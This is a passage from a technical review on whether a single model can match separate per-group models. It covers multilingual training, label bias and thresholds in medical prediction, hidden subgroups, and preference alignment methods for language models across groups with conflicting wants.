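Foroutan and colleagues also increased the number of languages in the 3-billion-parameter model from 25 to 400, while keeping English at 40 billion tokens. When the other languages kept their natural shares, the English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When temperature sampling gave small languages more weight, the English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707. They attribute such increases partly to noisy text in the small languages. Adding 375 languages thus raised the English loss little or not at all, but the experiment doesn't show whether the 25-language model matched an English oracle, because it included no English-only model.

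Training order mattered in the experiments by Choi and colleagues, but it made no lasting difference to the non-English languages when Foroutan and colleagues introduced languages in stages. The loss on those languages ended up about the same. English improved in some schedules, mostly because those schedules contained more English.

Performance fell steeply when a much smaller model was trained on many languages. Rahbar (2026), in *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, trained a network with 1.49 million parameters to turn informal spellings such as "u" and "gr8" into standard words. The score is the share of the possible improvement over leaving the text unchanged that the model achieved. Averaged over ten languages, it was 0.31 for a model trained on one language, 0.32 for two and 0.19 for twelve. The English score was 0.38 for a model trained only on English and 0.09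 for one trained on English and eleven other languages.

The training limit may explain part of what looks like a severe conflict. Every run could take at most 8,000 steps of 256 tokens, which is enough for 58 passes over the English data alone but only 7 over the data for all twelve languages. In a control that fixed the total amount of data, the decline was steeper, at 52% instead of 40%. This control shows that the growing pool of data did not cause the decline, but it also left each language with less data. Rahbar acknowledges that the design doesn't separate the effects of shared parameters, reduced exposure and interference. Training the twelve-language model for eight times as many steps, or training a larger one, would have been a useful check.

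For two more languages, Spanish and Italian, the model's output was worse than the unchanged text in every run, but it improved as more languages were added to the training. These two had the fewest words to correct in their training data, about 550 and 920. The same small model therefore had too little capacity for some languages and too few examples of others.

### How much room languages need in principle

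Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, prove that a model's embeddings need very few extra dimensions to cover more languages. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, and the number of dimensions is the length of that list. The proof requires the embedding to meet two conditions. Within each language, the concepts must have the same order of similarity as in a good single-language embedding. Across languages, a word must be closer to its translations than to any word with a different meaning.

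Their construction works as follows.

1. **Start with the concepts.** Take a good embedding for one language, in which each concept is a vector of length 1.
2. **Give each language a label.** Add a few dimensions and choose one vector in them for each language. These labels are similar to each other but never identical.
3. **Join the two.** Represent a word by its concept vector followed by its language's label, rescaled to length 1.

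Suppose the labels also have length 1. Two words in the same language then have a similarity of (s + 1)/2, where s is the similarity of their concepts. If "dog" and "cat" have s = 0.8 and "dog" and "bark" have s = 0.4, the new similarities are 0.9 and 0.7 in every language, so the order stays the same. If the labels for English and German have a similarity of 0.9, "dog" and "Hund" have a similarity of (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95, which is higher than the 0.9 for "dog" and "cat", as the second condition requires.

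The model needs extra dimensions only to store the language labels. The number of distinct labels that fit grows exponentially with the number of added dimensions, so the dimensions needed grow only as the logarithm of the number of languages. Bafna and colleagues show that 30 extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages. They also prove that any other construction would need at least logarithmic growth.

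The theorem assumes that all languages share one set of concepts with the same relations between them, which removes most of the ways groups could conflict. It also leaves out the parameters a model needs to store each language's vocabulary and grammar, and it doesn't show that training would find such an embedding. Bafna and colleagues trained small four-layer models on up to 100 languages in eight set-ups. In four, every measure of the embedding got worse as languages were added. The other four generally kept plenty of data for the languages being scored, which again suggests that lost data caused much of the decline.

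*Exploring Geometric Representational Disparities Between Multilingual and Bilingual Translation Models* (Verma, Murray and Duh, 2023) compares models that translate from English into one language with models that translate into two. Each model was scored from 0 to 1 on how evenly it spreads its internal representations over the available dimensions. For Chinese sentences, the decoder scored 0.142 in the Chinese oracle and 0.106 in a joint model for Chinese and Russian. Much of the difference came from information about which language to produce.

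The joint model's less even use of its dimensions could plausibly cause interference, but it doesn't always reduce quality. The joint model used its dimensions less evenly than the oracle for both Chinese and Russian. Its BLEU score was 1.5 points lower than the oracle's for Chinese but equal for Russian. With a small German dataset, the joint model used its dimensions much less evenly than the oracle and still scored 2.7 points higher.

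### Adding capacity in different ways

A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so it can store more parameters than it uses for any one token. Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, used this design to separate storage from compute per token. They trained 64 configurations with 1 to 32 experts on 1 to 200 languages.

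They then measured how much the loss on 12 languages rose when the model was trained on 200, keeping the parameters used per token and the training tokens per language fixed. The average increase was 0.080 with one expert, 0.032 with 16 and 0.014 with 32, so going from one expert to 32 cut the increase by 83%. In repeated runs with about 190 million active parameters, the reduction ranged from 66% to 84% across three random seeds.

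Much of the penalty in the ordinary models thus came from a shortage of stored parameters. However, the experts require extra storage. In one comparison, the models used about 190 million parameters per token, with a storage limit of 2.2 billion. Experts may also specialize by language, which makes the result less surprising. Dag and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's early and late layers sent different languages to different experts, while the middle layers shared experts across languages.

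The length of training also affected the result. Early in training, the largest models had a lower loss on the 12 languages when the data included 188 others. Later, their loss was higher with the other languages than without them. This reversal took about 2.7 times as much compute with 32 experts as with one. A short experiment can therefore find a match that a longer one would not, because data from other languages helps less once a model has trained on plenty of data in the language itself.

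Dag and colleagues also asked what it takes to keep the original languages at their previous level when a model with 32 experts grows from 50 languages to 200:

| What stays the same for the 50 original languages | Compute needed |
|---|---|
| Training tokens per language | 1.75 times |
| Average loss | 1.92 times |
| Loss of every language, or better | 2.32 times |

When the average had recovered, results for 32 of the 50 languages were still worse than before. The model would fail the oracle-matching test unless the tolerance covered those losses. The last figure comes from a configuration that succeeded, so one that uses less compute may also work.

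Kesen, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*, found a similar effect of size in models that read text as images. They gave every language the same amount of data and training. In models with 86 million parameters, going from 4 languages to 16 lowered scores on the original four languages on all five benchmarks. A 16-language model with 307 million parameters scored higher on those four languages than the 4-language model did, again on all five benchmarks.

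Four models with 86 million parameters, each covering four languages, would have 344 million in total. The larger joint model has 307 million, so it compares well on total size for the original languages. Kesen and colleagues did not train a 4-language model with 307 million parameters, which might have done better still. They also increased the batch size and learning rate with the number of languages, so the smaller models differ in more than their language mix.

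The English results include a model that is closer to an oracle. On a set of English tasks, an English-only model with 86 million parameters scored 78.7, the 16-language model of the same size scored 73.3, and the larger 16-language model scored 79.6. The English-only model was trained on four times as much English as either of the others. Its lead over the smaller 16-language model therefore reflects both the extra English data and the harm from sharing a model with other languages. The larger model scored higher despite both disadvantages.

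### Adding languages after pretraining

Developers usually train a language model on general text, then fine-tune it for particular tasks. In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuning with 220 training runs on five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were school mathematics and API calling, in which a model must produce a correctly formatted command for another program.

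Earlier studies often replaced English examples with examples in other languages and found that performance in English fell. Dhaliwal and colleagues point out that this design cannot show whether the drop came from the model's limited capacity or from the loss of English data. They instead gave every language translations of the same examples and kept the number of examples per language fixed. With up to ten languages, accuracy generally rose or stayed level. The only clear decline was on API calling in the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, where accuracy improved up to four or five languages and then fell slightly.

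In this study, the English-only model was often a weak reference even for English. Adding one other language improved English accuracy in 75% of the comparisons, with median gains of 0.9 percentage points on API calling and 3.4 on mathematics. The translated examples gave the model more training on the same task, so a joint model could match an English oracle without showing that it had the capacity for unrelated groups. All five models had also learned many languages before the experiment began, and the experiment used only ten languages, compared with hundreds in the pretraining studies.

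### What carries over to other groups

Evidence from multilingual models shows that failing to match every group's best result at one model size does not reliably predict failure at other sizes. In translation, a 16-fold increase in parameters eliminated severe interference, and a further fourfold increase produced a gain. The model size needed also seems to grow much more slowly than the number of groups, as long as the groups have as much in common as languages do.

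A sentence about a blood test means much the same in Finnish and Hindi, so a network can learn the content once and use it for both. Dhaliwal and colleagues created this overlap in their data by translating the same problems, and Bafna and colleagues assume it in their proof. A network can share less between groups that want different content. For example, users who prefer cautious advice and users who prefer bold advice may ask the same question in English, but good answers for one group may be poor examples for the other.

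Shaham and colleagues added a tag for the target language to every sentence, and in most of the other studies the text itself shows which language it is in. A model with enough capacity can then respond to each language differently. Extra capacity does not help when the input lacks such a signal, as with the unlabelled units at hospitals A and B or the identical inputs in Wang and colleagues' threshold and interval example.

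Medical groups can also have far less data than languages. The smallest language in the translation experiments had 156,000 sentence pairs, while the hospitals in Fed-Heart had between 123 and 303 patients. A network 16 times larger would be more likely to overfit those patients' data than to find shared structure. For groups of this size, developers may learn more by adding patients than by enlarging the model.

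## Faulty labels, metrics and group definitions

More patients or a larger model can bring a joint model closer to its oracles, but neither helps if the labels are wrong, the score is misleading or the groups are badly defined, because these faults affect the oracles too.

### Oracles that learn wrong labels

*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) defines label bias as a systematic mismatch between the label in the data and the outcome that matters, where the mismatch differs between groups. It often arises because developers use a convenient stand-in for that outcome, such as the cost of a patient's care or a learned reward that a language model can exploit.

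*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted costs as a measure of need, but less money was spent on Black patients because they had unequal access to care. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Removing this disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. An oracle trained only on Black patients' costs would also have learned the lower spending, so a joint model that matched it would have had the same fault.

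Suppose that half the patients at hospitals A and B live nearby and half live far away. At both hospitals, complications occur in 20% of nearby patients and 40% of distant ones. Hospital A records them all. Hospital B misses three quarters of the complications in distant patients because they are treated elsewhere, so its records show a 10% rate for those patients. The loss is squared error. B's oracle learns this 10% rate, while a group-blind joint model with two thirds of its patients from A learns a 30% rate for distant patients.

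| Model | Predicted risk, nearby | Predicted risk, distant | Loss on B's records | Loss on B's true outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's oracle | 20% | 10% | 0.125 | 0.245 |
| Group-blind joint model | 20% | 30% | 0.145 | 0.205 |
| True risks | 20% | 40% | 0.170 | 0.200 |

The oracle scores best on the recorded labels, but the joint model predicts the true outcomes better. With a tolerance of 0.01, the joint model fails the test at hospital B, and a model that knew every true risk would fail by more. A group-aware model that copied the oracle would pass with no measured excess, although its true excess would be 0.045. Label bias therefore makes the test too easy for models that reproduce the bias and too hard for models that avoid it, so neither result shows whether one model can serve both hospitals.

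Telling the model which hospital a patient attends would make its predictions of true risk worse here. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, study models that predict a stand-in for the true outcome. They prove that a model without an extra input predicts the true outcome at least as well as the fuller model if, among cases that are otherwise alike, the fuller model's predictions have zero or negative correlation with the true outcome. In the example, the predicted risk of distant patients changes from 40% to 10% depending on the hospital, but their true risk is the same at both. Extra inputs still help when the label differs from the truth only by independent noise, such as purely random recording errors.

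A joint model that cannot identify the group may therefore limit the harm that bad labels do to a group. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, tested this on eleven combinations of a medical image dataset and a way of dividing its patients into two groups. They marked 25% of one group's positive training cases as negative and scored the resulting models on correct labels. Where a classifier had difficulty predicting the group from the image (AUC below 0.9), accuracy did not fall significantly. They explain that the mislabelled group mostly recovered because the model applied to it what it had learned from the other group's correct labels. The mislabelled group lost more accuracy as the groups became easier to tell apart. An oracle trained only on that group could not have learned from the other group's correct labels.

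### Labels made by software

Image datasets often contain outlines drawn by software, because expert outlines are expensive. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) used 1,506 breast scans with both kinds of tumour outline for every patient. A model's score measured how much its outlines overlapped the reference outlines, from 0 to 1. The gap in score between older and younger patients was 0.040 against the expert outlines and 0.056 against the software's. Training the model on the software's outlines instead widened the gap against the expert outlines to 0.066.

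Labels made by software can also make differences look smaller. In *False Confidence*, Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) scored the same predictions for 76 neck scans against expert outlines and against those of a second model trained on overlapping expert data. With the second model's outlines, the average overlap rose from 0.897 to 0.973, and the spread between age groups shrank from 2.7 points to 0.6. The two models made many of the same errors, which were not counted when one was scored against the other. If an oracle and a joint model both resemble the software that made the labels, the difference between them could shrink in the same way, which would make a fixed tolerance too easy to meet.

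Developers can look for label bias by training a model on part of the data and counting how often its confident predictions contradict the labels in the rest. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) tested this on photographs of faces after shrinking the outlines of some women's faces. The rate of suspected errors for women rose from 3.1% with no faulty outlines to 15.0% when half were faulty, while the rate for men stayed near 3%. When all the women's outlines were faulty, the signal weakened because the model had learned the fault.

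The same experiment shows why the measured gap is a poor substitute for this check. As the share of faulty outlines rose from 50% to 75%, the measured gap between men and women fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, while the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0.

The most direct check is to have experts relabel a random sample from each group, without seeing the existing labels, and then score the oracle and the joint model against the new labels. If their ranking reverses, the original ranking was due to the original labels.

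### Why an ideal model scores differently across groups

Even with perfect labels, a difference in scores between groups doesn't necessarily mean that the model could do better for one of them. Suppose a model correctly estimates every patient's exact risk of a complication, which is either 5% or 50%, and flags the patients at 50%.

| Hospital | Patients at 50% risk | Squared error | Complications flagged in advance |
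|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0.088 | 71% |
| B | 50% | 0.149 | 91% |

Hospital B looks worse served when measured by squared error, and hospital A does when measured by the true positive rate, the share of complications that are flagged. But no model could estimate the risks better at either hospital.

The oracle-matching test avoids this problem if it scores both models on the same patients. Suppose B's reference comes from a year when 20% of its patients were at high risk, but the developers score the joint model on patients from a year when half were. An ideal joint model would appear to have an excess loss of 0.061. If the mix had changed in the other direction, a poor model could pass. Developers can detect this error by scoring the oracle again on the new patients.

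*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* sets out which comparisons between groups remain valid. Its method weights each case in the whole population so that the population has the same mix of inputs, outcomes or predicted risks as the group being evaluated. If the group's score still differs from the weighted population's, the mix does not explain the difference. Which of these to match depends on how the groups differ.

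| Difference between the groups | Group-blind model | Ideal group-aware model |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of inputs, with the same risk for the same input | Inputs | Inputs or predicted risk |
| Outcome rate, with the same mix of inputs for each outcome | Outcome | Predicted risk |
| Risk for the same input, in other cases | None of the three | Predicted risk |

The study applied this method to California census records, comparing racial and ethnic groups. When the task was predicting who had public health insurance, differences in the inputs generally did not explain why performance differed between groups, and using group membership improved predictions for nearly every group. When the task was predicting income, the inputs explained more of the differences in performance, and using group membership helped less.

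These comparisons cannot replace an oracle. If the groups differ only in their mix of inputs, a group-blind model that predicts a 10% risk for everyone passes the comparison with inputs held fixed, just as an ideal model does. The comparison shows that the model makes similar predictions for similar patients, but not whether those predictions could be better.

Selective records can make a group's oracle look better than a more accurate joint model. Suppose hospital B keeps the records of all patients with complications but only half of the others. A true complication risk of 20% then appears in the records as 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.40) = 33%. B's oracle learns to predict 33% and scores well on held-out records, while a joint model that correctly predicted 20% would appear to underestimate the risk.

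Whether any comparison survives depends on what determines which cases enter the data:

- If it is only the inputs or the group, an ideal group-aware model is still right for the whole population.
- If it is only the outcome, the predicted risks are wrong, but patients with the same predicted risk still have the same true risk in every group.
- If it is the outcome together with the inputs or the group, neither guarantee holds.

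If the records selectively leave out patients, matching the best result for every group can be meaningless, and held-out data from the same source will not reveal the problem. Developers need to know how cases entered the data, or follow up a sample of the patients who were left out.

### Thresholds that look like a benefit of separate models

Many systems turn a risk into a decision by comparing it with a threshold. Suppose half of hospital B's patients have a true risk of 60% and half have a risk of 10%. The oracle predicts these risks exactly, while the joint model predicts 45% and 5%. If both flag patients above 50%, the oracle is wrong for 25% of patients, while the joint model flags nobody and is wrong for 35%. Lowering the joint model's threshold at B to 40% cuts its error rate to 25% too. The joint model ranks B's patients as well as the oracle, so the 10-point gap came from the threshold.

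*An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021) found signs of this confound in four policy problems. In each, an organization could help only a limited number of cases, so the model had to pick those at highest risk.

| Predicted event | Cases in the data | Cases selected |
|---|---|---|
| Person booked into jail within a year | 61,192 | 500 |
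| Housing violation within a year | 4,593 | 500 |
| Pupil not returning to school | 801,242 | 10,000 |
| School project not fully funded within four months | 210,310 | 1,000 |

The researchers trained many models on past data and tested them on later periods. They measured accuracy as the share of selected cases in which the event occurred, and fairness as the ratio of two groups' true positive rates. Models chosen only for accuracy had disparities of 30% to 100%.

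Lamba and colleagues then built composites, which use a different model for each group. In one version, they picked each group's model from those trained on everyone. In the other, they also considered models trained on that group alone. Both versions used group-specific thresholds that equalized the true positive rates. The composites consistently reduced the disparities, mostly without losing accuracy. One ordinary model with group-specific thresholds did about as well on both measures, so using separate models added little.

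In a preliminary experiment, Lamba and colleagues replaced the composites' group-specific thresholds with one common threshold. The composites were then neither more accurate nor fairer than the original model, though the researchers give no figures. A score of 0.6 from one model may not mean the same risk as 0.6 from another, so a common threshold can put composites at a disadvantage. The comparison in which both approaches had group-specific thresholds is better evidence that the thresholds accounted for most of the composites' gains.

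In the housing problem, which had by far the least data, training the models separately made the composite considerably less accurate and reversed the disparity.

If each oracle has its own threshold but the joint model must use one threshold for all groups, the joint model will find it too hard to match the oracles. The test is too easy if only the joint model can adjust its threshold by group. Developers can detect either problem by giving both sides the same freedom to set thresholds, or by comparing how well the models rank patients within each group, which does not depend on a threshold. If the gap disappears, the hospital may need a second threshold instead of a second model, provided it is allowed to use group membership in its decisions.

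If only 500 cases can be selected, for example, and an oracle can give all 500 places to its own group, a joint model that has to divide them between two groups may do worse than the oracle even with perfect predictions. The developers should give each oracle only the places that its group would receive under the joint model.

### Subgroups that the oracle neglects

An oracle that minimizes average loss can perform poorly on part of its own group, just as a joint model can perform poorly on a whole group. For example, if 10% of hospital B's patients have pacemakers, the hospital's oracle could perform poorly on those patients.

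| Model | Loss without pacemaker | Loss with pacemaker | Average loss at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's oracle | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| First joint model | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Second joint model | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

Both joint models match the oracle, but the hidden subgroup of patients with pacemakers makes the match too easy. If a model trained with more attention to pacemakers could reach a loss of 0.37 on those patients, then the oracle and the first joint model both have a loss 0.20 higher than that, and the second joint model has a loss 0.38 higher.

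Training for the worst-served group doesn't solve this by itself, because methods such as group DRO need the groups to be known or at least approximated (*Beyond Metadata*, 2026). Developers can start with the groups on record, then use an algorithm to look for others.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, did this for a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. They sorted images into 15 clusters using the model's predictions and image features from a separate, general-purpose model. Accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 across groups based on recorded attributes, such as age, sex and the direction of the X-ray, and from 0.61 to 0.92 across the clusters. In one cluster, where men and people with a high body mass index were common, the model had an accuracy of 0.89 but found only 10% of the enlarged hearts.

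A cluster's low score doesn't by itself show neglect. In the cluster with an accuracy of 0.61, the model rated nearly every image as positive, and about 61% of the patients had enlarged hearts. The clustering used the model's own predictions, so it could group images that are difficult for the model, some of which may be difficult for any model. Training an oracle on similar images would show whether better predictions are possible. Developers should find the clusters in one set of images and compare the models on another, so that they don't mistake chance errors for a subgroup.

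Bissoto and colleagues took a step in this direction by using group DRO to train a model that gave more weight to a cluster in which pacemakers were common. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for patients with and without enlarged hearts, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on images with pacemakers. The test covered only 200 such images, so chance could explain the gain.

The clusters also depend on the features the algorithm uses. When Bissoto and colleagues replaced the general-purpose image features with features from a biomedical model, four of the 15 clusters were linked to lung disease, compared with none before. A joint model that matches the oracles on one set of clusters could still perform poorly for patients whom another set would reveal.

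## Groups of people who want different things from a language model

Hospitals that share a model all want accurate predictions, but people who use a language model may disagree about what a good answer is. Experts could not settle that disagreement by relabelling the data. If some people want short summaries and others want long ones, neither group is mistaken.

Developers usually collect preferences by showing people two responses to a prompt and recording which one they choose. A reward model learns from these choices to give each response a score, called its reward. The policy is the language model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the policy to produce responses with a high reward, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the starting model. In direct preference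 optimization (DPO), they train the policy directly on the choices, without a reward model.

A group's oracle can be a reward model or a policy. A reward model trained on the group's choices estimates how well a model can predict what the group prefers, while a policy trained for the group estimates how well a model can satisfy it. A joint reward model that receives the group as an input may predict every group's choices as well as the oracles do, but this doesn't guarantee that a joint policy can match the oracle policies, because a policy that doesn't know who is asking has to give everyone the same mix of responses to a given prompt.

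### Two styles for one prompt

Suppose two groups send the same request for advice, but one wants a cautious answer and the other a bold one. A policy that cannot tell the groups apart gives the cautious answer with probability p and the bold answer otherwise, so it satisfies the cautious group at a rate of p and the bold group at a rate of 1 − p. Each group's oracle always gives the answer that group wants, so its rate is 1. The policy therefore falls short by 1 − p for the cautious group and p for the bold group. These shortfalls add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more.

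As with the unlabelled blood tests at hospitals A and B, giving the model the user's group removes the conflict, but making the model larger does not. Partial information about the group also helps. If earlier messages indicate the right group 90% of the time for both groups, a policy that relies on them satisfies each group 90% of the time.

The training objective determines p. In this table, 90% of users want cautious answers:

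| Aim of training | p | Cautious group satisfied | Bold group satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average satisfaction | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Same mix of answers as users want | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Highest satisfaction for the worst-served group | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Any of these, with the group known | varies by group | 1 | 1 |

The last row assumes that developers pursue the aim within each group. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) separates several goals that researchers often mix up, including matching how common each view is in a population and responding faithfully to a stated perspective. Only the second resembles matching each group's oracle. The paper also shows that a model can match the overall rate while misrepresenting each group. If two equally large groups choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, a model that swaps these rates still matches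 the overall rate of 50%.

Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, observed the conflict during DPO training on opinions about global issues. They measured the margin by which training had shifted the policy towards chosen responses over rejected ones. The margin grew for the most common opinions, but for the least common it stayed negative and kept falling. When two people make opposite choices between the same two responses, raising the margin for one choice lowers it equally for the other. In their method, GDPO, the model first states an opinion and then writes a response that fits it, so opposite choices no longer share an input. But GDPO aims to reproduce the mix of opinions in a population, as in the table's second row, so its success wouldn't show that a model had matched each group's oracle.

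### A faulty reward model or a real conflict

Most reward models assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which

probability of choosing y₂ over y₁ = σ(r(y₂) − r(y₁)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a person is equally likely to prefer either of two responses with equal rewards, and has a 98% chance of preferring a response whose reward is higher by 4. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot always represent a mixture of groups, even when each group follows the formula exactly.

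In an invented example, a model can give a rude, a curt or a friendly answer. Half the users are tolerant and object only to rudeness, so their rewards for the three answers are 0, 4 and 4. The other half are exacting and like only the friendly answer, so their rewards are 0, 0 and 4.

| Choice | Tolerant users | Exacting users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curt over rude | 98% | 50% | 74% |
| Friendly over curt | 50% | 98% | 74% |
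| Friendly over rude | 98% | 98% | 98% |

In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. Odds of 2.86 to 1 for each of the first two choices imply odds of 8.2 to 1 for the last, a probability of 89%. The true probability is 98%, so no single set of rewards fits all three rows.

But these groups don't conflict over what the policy should do, because a policy that always gives the friendly answer matches both oracles. A joint reward model can also fit well when groups do conflict. If equal numbers of users want cautious and bold advice, each style wins half of the comparisons, and a reward model that scores them equally fits the pooled data perfectly, even though the conflict is as severe as it can be. The fit of a joint reward model is therefore a poor guide to whether one policy can serve everyone.

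Pooled choices also hide how strongly people feel. Shirali and colleagues describe a population in which 90% slightly prefer one response, by 0.5 in reward, and 10% find it offensive and prefer the alternative by 10.5. The alternative has the higher average reward, but people choose the first response 56% of the time. The figure would also be 56% if everyone preferred the first response by 0.24. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably rank responses by average reward from anonymous choices, however many choices it has.

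Their example about summaries shows how a faulty reward and a real conflict can add up. Three equally common types of user have these rewards:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium ones | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative, so RLHF or DPO on pooled choices ranks them first, although their average reward is the lowest. A policy that always writes medium summaries gives every type of user a reward of 1, which is 3 below the best result for users who like long or short summaries. A policy that alternates between short and long summaries lowers the largest shortfall to 2. No policy that treats all users alike can do better, because the rewards of those two types add up to at most 4. Correcting the reward can therefore remove a third of the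 largest shortfall, but the rest comes from a real conflict between the two types.

A joint model might also fall short of a group's oracle because of how the developers chose responses to compare. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards by political leaning for 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. For 306 of these questions, changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the ranking learned from pooled choices, even with unlimited data.

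To correct the reward, developers need to know something about who made each choice. One method uses only comparisons on which every type of user agrees. In an experiment with Llama-3-8B and three simulated types of user, who liked long, short and medium-length text, this raised a reward model's agreement with the true average reward from 89.6% to 93.9%, and DPO's from 67.4% to 71.7%. Training a reward model for each type and averaging their scores wastes less data. Both methods target the average reward, and a policy that maximizes it may still fall far short of some groups' oracles.

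### What groupwise distortion guarantees

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, bound how far a single policy falls short of a separate benchmark for every group at once. They consider one prompt with a fixed list of responses. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response, and a group's welfare is the average utility its members receive. A lottery is a fixed set of probabilities over the responses. The benchmark W_k* is the highest welfare that any one lottery could give group k without moving too far from a base lottery. Then

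distortion of policy π on group k = W_k* / W_k(π).

A distortion of 1 means that the group gets its full benchmark, and 1.25 means that it gets 80%. The benchmark assumes full knowledge of everyone's utilities, so poor training cannot weaken it as it can weaken an oracle. It can still be easy to beat, because it gives every member of the group the same lottery. For example, if half of users want cautious advice and half want bold advice, the best single lottery has a welfare of 0.5. A policy that knows each user's preference reaches 1, so its distortion for the group of all users is 0.5.

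The guarantees rest on these assumptions:

- The developers name the groups in advance. Groups may overlap, and the policy sees each user's memberships both in training and in use.
- Each user in training makes one comparison, and these users come from the population that the policy will serve.
- The policy and the benchmarks obey the same limit on distance from the base lottery.
- For the welfare results, each user chooses between two responses with probability σ(β × difference in utility), with the same β for everyone.

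The GLHF algorithm keeps a lottery for each group and gives each user a weighted mixture of their groups' lotteries. With high probability, no permitted lottery beats the resulting policy by much in comparisons averaged over the users in any group. The possible margin shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of training users in the group, and the number of groups adds only a logarithmic factor.

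Because the published constants are large, the formula requires about 190,000 users in a group to keep the margin below 0.1, assuming four responses, six groups, a distance limit of 0.5 and 95% confidence.

As the number of comparisons grows, each group's distortion is at most about

(β/2) · (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1).

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Limit on distortion |
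|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 |

The limit grows with β because people who choose very reliably reveal which response they prefer but not by how much. Brodkey and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a better factor in general. In the hardest cases, group membership carries no information about preferences. A few users care a great deal about one response while many slightly prefer the others, so every comparison splits users evenly.

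A stronger guarantee applies when a group's members want similar things. The residual is the average utility members would get from their personal favourites, minus W_k*. With unlimited comparisons, the policy's welfare falls below W_k* by at most the residual × (the factor above − 1). If β is 4, W_k* is 0.8 and the residual is 0.05, the distortion is at most 1.07 instead of 2.07. If all members share a favourite and the policy may always give it, the residual is zero and the distortion approaches 1. The guarantee therefore ensures a close match to W_k* only for groups whose members largely agree.

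Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, training it on one simulated comparison per person. They also had the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rate six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" as each of 16 personas. The table shows the highest distortion of any group, averaged over many runs.

| Policy | Coffee | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with group memberships | 1.08 | 1.07 |
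| The same algorithm without memberships | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning from human feedback, one lottery for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every response equally likely, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

The first two rows differ only in whether the policy knows the groups, so most of the gain comes from knowing them. For coffee, training one lottery for everyone left the worst-served group further from its benchmark than no training, because it raised average welfare but made several groups worse off. The theory gives no limit when users always choose the response they rated higher, as the simulated users did, so the results are much better than the proof guarantees. The real shortfalls may be even smaller, because Brodkey and colleagues picked each benchmark lottery using the same held-out ratings they used to score it, which tends to make the benchmark too high.

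### Methods that train one model for several groups

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a reward model for each group and then trains one policy to maximize the lowest reward among the groups. But people's choices determine rewards only up to an added constant. Suppose the cautious group's reward model scores the two styles 1 and 0, and the bold group's scores them 0 and 1. Maximizing the lowest reward gives p = 0.5. Adding 5 to both of the bold group's scores would not change its predicted choices, but the cautious group would then always have the lowest reward, so p would be 1. Shirali and colleagues rule out max–min aggregation for this reason. Measuring each group's shortfall from its own best reward avoids the problem because the constant cancels.

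*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) addresses a different weakness, the small number of choices that a small group provides for training its reward model. Its reward models share a layer trained on everyone's choices, followed by a separate output for each group. The paper compares this design with MaxMin-RLHF on two simulated pairs of groups. In film reviews, the majority wanted concise text and the minority wanted positive, concise text. In school mathematics, the majority wanted short, correct solutions and the minority wanted correct solutions with detailed, Socratic explanations. The table shows the minority's average score, from 0 to 1.

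| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
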